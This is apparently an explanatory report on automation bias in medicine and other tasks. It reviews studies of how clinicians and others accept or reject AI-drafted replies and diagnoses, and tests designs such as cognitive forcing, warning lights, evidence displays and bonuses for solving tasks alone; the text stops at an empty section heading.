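In July 2026, researchers from Dartmouth College presented *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. These were ordinary messages and replies from 2020 to 2024, at a hospital that wasn't using AI to answer patients. The researchers used almost all of the conversations to train AI models, and tested AI drafts against 700 replies by clinicians, 400 of them written for the study. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* summarises the result as a warning that doctors may take longer to edit a draft than to write a reply, but the researchers did not time anyone or watch anyone edit.

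For each message, a specially trained AI compared the draft with the clinician's reply sentence by sentence. It counted the matches (M), the sentences a clinician would have to delete from the draft (D) and those they would have to add (A). The researchers then calculated a score:

2M / (2M + D + A)

If a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has five, two of which match sentences in the draft, the clinician would have to delete eight sentences and add three. The score is then 4/15, or about 0.27. The best model scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as about a quarter less editing.

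This estimate gives deleting a sentence the same weight as writing one, although deleting is usually far quicker. In the example, the clinician would have to write only three sentences instead of five. A low score doesn't mean a draft is bad. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, slightly below the best AI.

The claim about time is an estimate by Burdick, a family doctor and co-author. He told Dartmouth that changing 75 percent of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing from scratch, and guessed that drafts become substantially helpful when doctors change less than 30 percent. He also said that doctors he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The Dutch pilot offers weak support for his first point. Clinicians who started from a draft but kept less than a tenth of it typically took 171 seconds,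 compared with 157 for those who started from a blank reply, although the first group may have been answering harder messages.

The Dartmouth study gives better evidence about omissions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, but AI models without special instructions did so in only 2 percent. The gap is probably smaller in everyday work, because the form clinicians filled in for the study reminded them to ask. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the clinician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft is obviously false, so a doctor who read it only for mistakes might well have sent it.

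### Obvious faults and plausible ones

The pilots and the simulation would both make sense if clinicians discard drafts that are plainly unsuitable but often miss errors in those that look plausible. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers some evidence for this. The researchers ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. It found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The used drafts were less likely to answer the question incompletely, greet the patient by the wrong name or include another patient's data. But they were slightly more likely to overlook a need for more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) or to leave out advice about when to seek help (by 0.4 points).

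The second part of this result is much less certain than the first, because 1.1 percentage points of 132 drafts is only one or two messages, which could easily be chance. The checker also examined the drafts rather than the replies patients received, so clinicians may have fixed some of the errors before sending.

A discarded draft does not prove that someone checked it. The checker found 989 errors in 1,438 discarded drafts, so at least 449 of them had no detected error. Some of these may reflect underreliance, but in other cases the clinician may have preferred their own words, or the message may have needed no reply.

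Clinicians can use few drafts and still miss most of the errors in those they use, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 drafts are obviously faulty, 20 have a subtle error and 680 are sound. Clinicians discard the obviously faulty drafts and use 30 percent of the rest, or 210 drafts, six of which have a subtle error. If they miss two-thirds of these errors, as in the simulation, four faulty replies reach patients. If they come to trust the drafts more and use all 700 plausible ones, about 13 faulty replies reach patients, even though clinicians check each draft as carefully as before.

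Clinicians may start to use more drafts, because newer tools seem to write better replies than GPT-4, the 2023 model tested in the table's pilots. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared draft replies to 51 messages. They rated the drafts from two hospital-run models above Epic's and thought those drafts would need less editing.

Hospitals could test this explanation with records that many already keep. Doctors would mark the errors in a random sample of drafts, without knowing which drafts their colleagues had used, then look for the same errors in the replies that patients received. This would show how often clinicians missed false statements and how often they missed omissions. Logs of whether the clinician opened the patient's record before replying would help to distinguish clinicians who checked the draft but missed an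 error from those who didn't check.

A hospital could test whether drafts make replies worse by showing drafts for a randomly chosen half of messages and having doctors grade all the replies without knowing which had drafts. The simulation lacked this comparison. The study would have to be large. At the rates in the example, it would take about 17,000 messages with drafts to find 100 drafts that were used and had a subtle error, though UCHealth's pilot alone produced more than 21,000 drafts.

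## AI suggestions in medical diagnosis

In most pilots of AI-drafted replies, nobody knows how many drafts were wrong. Researchers who study diagnosis can avoid this problem by giving doctors old cases with known answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, did so with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms (breast x-rays). For each one they chose a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide whether a woman needs further tests. What looked like an AI system suggested a category every time, and 12 of its suggestions were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

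| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Their accuracy still fell by almost half, though the exact figure is uncertain because the group had only five people.

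The errors in the table include cases where a radiologist rejected the AI's category and then picked another wrong one, so the figures aren't quite miss rates, and inexperienced readers may have accepted fewer than 80 percent of the wrong suggestions. They were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that could send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

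### Ten right suggestions before the first wrong one

The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists who recognised that the first ten were correct had a good reason to trust the AI. By Laplace's rule of succession, ten correct suggestions in a row leave a chance of 1/12, or about 8 percent, that the next is wrong. The actual error rate in the remaining cases was 30 percent, so even a perfectly logical radiologist would have begun those cases trusting the AI too much.

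It isn't clear how much the ten correct suggestions at the start mattered, because no group started with wrong ones. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and wrong suggested diagnoses made no difference to whether doctors accepted later ones. The first three figures made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' study either. The radiologists in Dratsch's study read faster as the experiment went on, but either practice or trust could explain that.

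Sánchez lists the simulated AI and its high error rate among the experiment's limitations. The error rate determines whether an AI like this would do more good than harm. Dratsch and colleagues had no group without AI, so their study doesn't show how often inexperienced radiologists choose the right category on their own. If they do so 65 percent of the time, and get 79.7 percent right with a correct suggestion and 19.8 percent with a wrong one, the AI improves their average as long as it is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, they would get about 77 percent right.

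AI has improved results in real breast screening. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44 percent less reading to do. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had often trusted it when it wrongly cleared a woman.

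Doctors have also been much better than Dratsch's radiologists at catching errors in an older kind of automated reading. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted an electrocardiogram machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Even so, 10 percent of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

### Flawed advice for doctors trained in AI

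A language model can generate reasons for its diagnosis, which may make a mistake more persuasive than a wrong category on a screen. Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from accepting such mistakes in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice and conventional sources. Half of the doctors got the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

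Three other doctors scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They did not know which group an answer came from. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

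The flawed advice covered only half of that group's cases, so its effect on those cases must have been larger than the overall difference between the groups. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, doctors given flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by advice they didn't read, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

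Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A mislabelled blood test or a senior colleague's confident mistake could also lower a doctor's score. If so, the lower scores do not necessarily show automation bias, because a doctor who gives proper weight to an adviser that is usually right will still sometimes accept its mistakes.

### Control groups that would settle the question

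Two more groups would help show which reading is right. One would receive no advice, which would make it possible to measure how much of the 14-point gap comes from harm done by the wrong advice. Part of the gap may come from the benefit of error-free advice, which presumably helped the doctors who received it. The other group would see the same wrong advice labelled as coming from a different source with the same record of accuracy, such as a colleague.

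Suppose that doctors diagnose 75 percent of difficult cases correctly without advice and 62 percent with wrong advice from an AI. If they also score 62 percent when the wrong advice comes from an equally reliable colleague, the AI label adds no harm, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If they score 72 percent with the colleague's advice, most of the harm comes from the AI label, and "automation bias" is the right name for it.

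*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors with and without AI advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation and proposed diagnoses, but in 120 randomly chosen consultations the doctor couldn't see its suggestions.

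When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40 percent). Most of what looks like overreliance might therefore have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and the same symptoms misled both doctor and machine. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, and the adjusted estimate ranges from 3 percentage points fewer matches with the AI visible to 37 more.

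Doctors moved towards correct suggestions about as much as they moved towards wrong ones. Based on the paper's counts, they agreed with a correct suggestion 82 percent of the time when they could see it and 64 percent when they couldn't. Their accuracy still improved overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. They could give up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in an estimated 75 percent of consultations with the AI and 62 percent without it. One of the authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

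The AI seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 percentage points, and to do harm with the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8. Part of this pattern may be due to chance. The researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without AI got wrong, based on only about three consultations per case. If three doctors happened to miss a case, it counted as hard, but the next few doctors would probably have done better even without AI.

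*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, that gives clearer evidence of harm. Wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI. This result doesn't show that wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a machine than from a person.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked for their judgement before and after a further piece of evidence. They randomly presented this evidence as either an AI's prediction or the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, and kept its accuracy the same. The doctors changed their beliefs 41 percent less in response to the AI's prediction than to the dipstick result, and about a third largely ignored the AI.

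The doctors gave the AI's suggestions less weight than dipstick results, the opposite of what automation bias would predict, unless they gave both too much weight. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, Greek teachers followed an AI's harsh marks more closely than a colleague's. Both results can be true, because the doctors' other source was a familiar instrument rather than a colleague.

### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

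Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, next tried to warn doctors about bad advice. They gave six cases to 72 doctors who had AI training, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and, beside each piece of advice, an accuracy rating shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz, red meant low confidence.

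The display used the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Qazi and colleagues report that the doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That overall score mixes cases with good and bad advice. Red lights may have helped doctors reject errors, and green lights may have led them to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the lights together, so the trial can't show which helped. The benchmark figure was also a poor guide to these six cases, because it described ChatGPT's own answers and the researchers had corrupted half of the answers used in the trial.

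A red light on sound advice wastes the doctor's time and may lead them to change a correct answer. A green light on wrong advice is more dangerous, because it can reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked. In an invented example, doctors without lights catch 40 percent of the AI's errors. With lights, they catch 90 percent of those marked red and none of those marked green. If the models mark 80 percent of the errors red, doctors catch 72 percent of all errors. If the models mark only 40 percent red, doctors catch 36 percent, slightly fewer than without lights. The models must mark about 44 percent of the errors red for doctors to do as well as they would without lights.

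The three models probably found errors more easily in the trial than they would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors and the models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and then all three ratings will be high. Averaging can also hide a disagreement. If two models rate the advice at 95 out of 100 and the third, which has spotted the error, rates it at 20, the average is 70.

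In a hospital, a larger share of red lights would also be false alarms. Suppose that the models mark 80 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of sound advice red. When half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, about 11 percent of red lights are false alarms. If only 5 percent of the advice is wrong, about 70 percent are, and doctors may stop paying attention to them.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

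In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists used chest x-rays to estimate how likely patients were to have various conditions. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They were more accurate on average when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

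The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but generally not far enough, a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. On its own, it can't make a doctor's decisions worse, because someone who moves only part of the way from their own estimate to the correct one will make either the decision they would have made alone or the one that all the evidence supports.

The AI made some diagnoses worse because radiologists also counted the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition (odds of 1 to 9), and a faint shadow is three times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should triple the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. An AI that has detected only the same shadow will also report 25 percent, which adds no information. But a radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence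 will triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. A radiologist who gives the report half the weight of independent evidence, multiplying the odds by the square root of three, still ends up at 37 percent.

That radiologist undervalues the AI in general but is still misled by it in this case. Agarwal's findings don't contradict Dratsch's, because people can neglect good suggestions and also follow bad ones. The Danish doctors also counted the same information twice when they saw the AI's prediction alongside a redundant signal. They treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative, though they weren't. Despite their scepticism, they prescribed more antibiotics when they saw the AI's prediction.

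In Agarwal's experiment, the AI's estimates improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI's confidence was very high and worsened them when it was low. Diagnoses also improved when the radiologists themselves were uncertain, but got worse when they were confident. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. The AI used a 2019 method and gave only probabilities, so radiologists might respond differently to a modern system that explains its estimates.

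Doctors have also made poor use of language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested doctors with and without GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Sánchez reports that doctors scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors would have done much better if they had submitted the model's answers.

How a model presents its answer may affect how often doctors accept its mistakes. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80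 percent of cases when it was at the top of the list, and in about 30 percent when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

The radiologists may have found GPT-4's reasoning easier to check than its lists of diagnoses. But the model was also more accurate when it gave reasoning, with 80 percent of its top diagnoses right, compared with 65 percent in the lists. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

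### Fifteen seconds with an AI report

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors in real clinics were copying an AI's assessments. They ran a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients described their symptoms to a chatbot before the appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without staff help, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it.

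A statistical classifier did no better than chance at telling the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the others. The researchers also found no significant differences when they compared medical histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments separately. If the specialists had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale, the two sets of notes should have differed.

The specialists clearly weren't pasting the chatbot's text into their notes, but the researchers had deliberately made that difficult by showing its report on the patient's phone. It is less clear whether the specialists checked its diagnoses. If the chatbot suggests what a specialist would normally write, the notes look the same whether or not the specialist checked the suggestion. Diagnoses in the notes agreed with the chatbot's in 67 percent of cases and disagreed in no more than 6 percent, and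 the specialists left the rest blank. Patients in the control group had no chatbot report, so it is unknown how often the specialists would have agreed with the chatbot without seeing its report.

The report probably had some influence, since 63 of the 72 specialists who found it useful for their decisions named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. But the researchers could measure overreliance only if they knew which suggestions were wrong, and they could hardly have planted errors in reports about real patients.

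### When deferring would help the patient

Some AI systems are now so accurate that a doctor who overrules them may do more harm than one who defers. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and debate the results before settling on an answer. Microsoft tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news article, that it was right in 83 percent of them. General physicians were right in 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 percent without. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

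In 100 of the very hard cases, a physician like those in the study would make 64 errors working alone and 17 by accepting every diagnosis from MAI-DxO. The physician would then miss 100 percent of MAI-DxO's errors, but the patients would still be much better off.

Reviewing the AI's diagnoses would improve on accepting them all only if the physician fixed more errors than they introduced. Suppose the physician can correct 36 percent of the AI's 17 errors, the same share of cases they get right alone. That would fix about six diagnoses, but overturning just 7.4 percent of the 83 right ones would cancel the benefit. Even 36 percent is probably optimistic, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. On the emergency cases, the same reasoning gives about nine corrections, which the physician would cancel by overturning 12 percent of the right diagnoses.

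According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also tends to outperform doctors who work with AI, so human oversight could make care worse.

However, a doctor can often check a diagnosis better by ordering a test than by trying to work it out again, which is the method this arithmetic assumes. A family doctor who would never have thought of a rare hormone disorder can order the blood test for it once the AI has named it. The test may catch a wrong diagnosis far more reliably than the doctor's own judgement, just as running code can reveal a bug that a programmer would miss by reading. Testing is most valuable before surgery or a dangerous drug, when the patient has much more to lose than the cost of a test.

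Doctors can also contribute information that the AI lacks, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study did when they saw the clinical history. In a simulation, every question gets a true answer from the case file, but a real patient may forget to mention a medicine, or the record may contain someone else's test results. A doctor who notices that the patient doesn't match the record has a good reason to overrule even a very accurate AI, but finding its diagnosis surprising is not reason enough.

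The size of MAI-DxO's advantage over doctors in ordinary practice is also uncertain. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that Microsoft compared its system with generalists, although specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better.

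Doctors may also become worse at checking if they rely on AI for long. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall.

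Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If doctors there record a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's, researchers could compare both with the diagnosis that later tests confirm, and count how many of the AI's errors the doctors corrected and how many of its correct diagnoses they rejected.

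## Designs that make people check, and what they cost

Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's lets researchers measure how the AI changes their minds. It may also make the doctors harder to mislead, because they have already done the work that deferring to the AI would have saved them. Cognitive forcing relies on this principle. Other designs leave the AI's suggestions as easy to accept as before, but make checking less work, pay people for thinking, test them with known errors, or warn them that the AI can be wrong.

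A design that makes people reject more wrong suggestions may also make them reject more right ones, and most designs take up time. Experimental results that cover only the errors people avoided therefore leave out any right suggestions they rejected and the extra time they spent.

### Making acceptance slower

Many later studies of cognitive forcing build on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for taste and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the highest in carbohydrates.

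Some designs showed the suggestion at once. Others made people click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an answer first and then decide whether to change it. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. It combines the results for clicking, waiting and answering first because they did not differ significantly.

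| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps undid a little under half of the harm caused by wrong suggestions. But they barely changed accuracy over all the meals, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that people chose correctly in about 67 percent of those cases with a forcing step and 72 percent without one, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures and the gap may be smaller. If both effects held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the forcing steps would add about one correct answer per hundred meals where the AI was wrong and lose nearly five where it was right.

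A 30-second wait for each suggestion adds 50 minutes to every hundred. People rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, but not as more mentally demanding. They trusted the AI only slightly less with these designs, and the difference was not significant. The people who trusted the system most and most wanted to use it tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by asking users what they like could end up with one that lets more errors through.

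*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested further designs with advice from GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. Everyone answered before seeing the advice and again afterwards, so the experiment shows what other designs add once people have already given a first answer.

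One version of the advice left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. Another highlighted the words that the model had been least sure of, and a third ended with a reminder to verify the information. When people's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, they switched to the AI's answer this often:

| Version of the advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
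|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |

Leaving out the answer protected people from bad advice, and so did highlighting words. People seemed to do worse with these designs when the advice was good, but the differences were not statistically significant. Neither design significantly improved people's final accuracy.

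Leaving out the answer had a clearer drawback on the jar estimates. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 percent, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91 to 67 percent. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who got the ordinary version. Some probably decided the sum wasn't worth doing and kept their own estimate. Making a suggestion harder to use can turn overreliance into underreliance. All three changes also made people rate the advice as less helpful.

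Forcing people to think about an AI's plan might be more promising, because plans are easier to judge than single commands. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Each task came with an AI's plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving their final opinion, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third had to answer both questions. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

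According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who got that question overrelied significantly less than those who got the question about failure, but not significantly less than the control group, who just clicked "Proceed". After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group did worse than the control group, with less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that either question is better than none. Participants thought the question about failure was more helpful, although the people who answered only that question overrelied the most.

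Designs meant to make people check AI suggestions also failed in an experiment cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026). The 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, and none of the three designs tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which such designs may even have made automation bias worse.

The students who had to justify each decision about their research proposals did much better, accepting fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. This may be because writing a reason for accepting a change requires a student to consider whether the change is good. People can wait 30 seconds without thinking about a suggestion, and they can name an assumption behind a plan without deciding whether the plan is right.

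### Making checks cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, designers can make it easier instead of stopping people from accepting suggestions unchecked. In the first section's example, a check that took 0.05 in effort and caught 80 percent of errors was worth doing until the AI was right almost 97 percent of the time. If the check took a tenth of the effort, it would be worth doing until the AI was right about 99.7 percent of the time.

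Explanations can reduce the effort of checking, but only if they are easier to check than the answer itself. Suppose an AI gives 30 June as the end date of a contract. The reader can check this in seconds if the AI shows the clause with the date, but still has to search the contract if the explanation is only that the date follows from the usual renewal terms.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) supports this reasoning. When a task was hard, people used the AI's explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only its answers. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. A bonus for doing the task well also reduced overreliance. People gave up more pay for the AI's help when the task was harder or the explanations were clearer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance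 is at least partly "a strategic choice", which fits the idea that people are saving effort better than the idea that their attention is failing.

Evidence can be more useful than an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Every verdict came with a figure for the AI's certainty and two pieces of evidence that people could click to open. For each claim, people decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

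One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. But people who got explanations opened less of the evidence, perhaps because the explanations quoted the most relevant parts. They seem to have saved some effort without judging the verdicts any worse. People who trusted the AI more also relied less on the evidence.

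This is much more checking than researchers usually see. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked the links to other websites that came with an AI's answer. They think putting the evidence in the same window made people more willing to read it. The task may also have encouraged checking, since people who have agreed to check facts are more likely to do so than people who just want an answer. Because everyone could open the evidence, the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without it.

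When the researchers tried out an early version of the task, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Some people would evidently rather judge for themselves when the evidence is short and easy to reach. That is good for accuracy, but it means the AI saves them little time. After this trial, the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The session took about half an hour for eight claims, including the questionnaires.

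A quick check is also less useful if it catches fewer errors. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that the evidence was reliable. An AI that picked out misleading figures could probably have satisfied those participants just as quickly.

Designers could go further and show the evidence without a verdict. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review which found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. But showing too little can make people rely more on wrong answers. In an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, people relied on wrong answers most when they saw no explanation, less when they saw part of the AI's solution, and least when they saw all of it. A complete solution has more steps in which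 a reader can find the mistake.

### Paying people to think

The reviewer's pay can also change the bargain. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ to their model, which a person earns by solving a task alone and getting it right. The person then accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

When the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, the last term disappears and the person accepts only an AI that is at least as accurate as they are. For the person in the first section who is right 90 percent of the time, with λ = 0.1 and γ = β = 1, this bonus is about 0.11. A bonus of 0.3 would be too large, because the person would then work alone unless the AI was right at least 98.5 percent of the time.

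To test the idea, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. They could accept the answer or move to another screen and choose from 16 options. A third of them earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. The rest also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and available only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn up to £1.80.

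| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers, but they were slightly less accurate overall. In 45 percent of cases, they chose to solve the photograph themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, compared with 17 percent in the group with no bonus. These figures must include people who worked out the answer and happened to agree with the AI. But some participants admitted they were after the money, and one said they would "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was right.

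The targeted bonus appears to have worked better, especially where people had an advantage over the AI, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's significance results suggest. With 60 people in each group, a difference would have to be about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant on an ordinary test. The gain from 49.9 to 57.3 percent is 0.25 standard deviations, and the overall gain in accuracy is 0.09. The paper reports both as highly significant because it uses a weighted test, which seems to treat the sample as much larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant on either test.

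People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the number finished by the accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus and 17.0 for those with the flat one. The targeted bonus would be a poor choice for an employer who wanted as many correct answers as possible, though a hospital that has to diagnose every patient might prefer accuracy to speed.

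The targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong. High-confidence mistakes carry no bonus, so the design gives people no extra reason to check for the errors they are most likely to accept.

### Planting known errors

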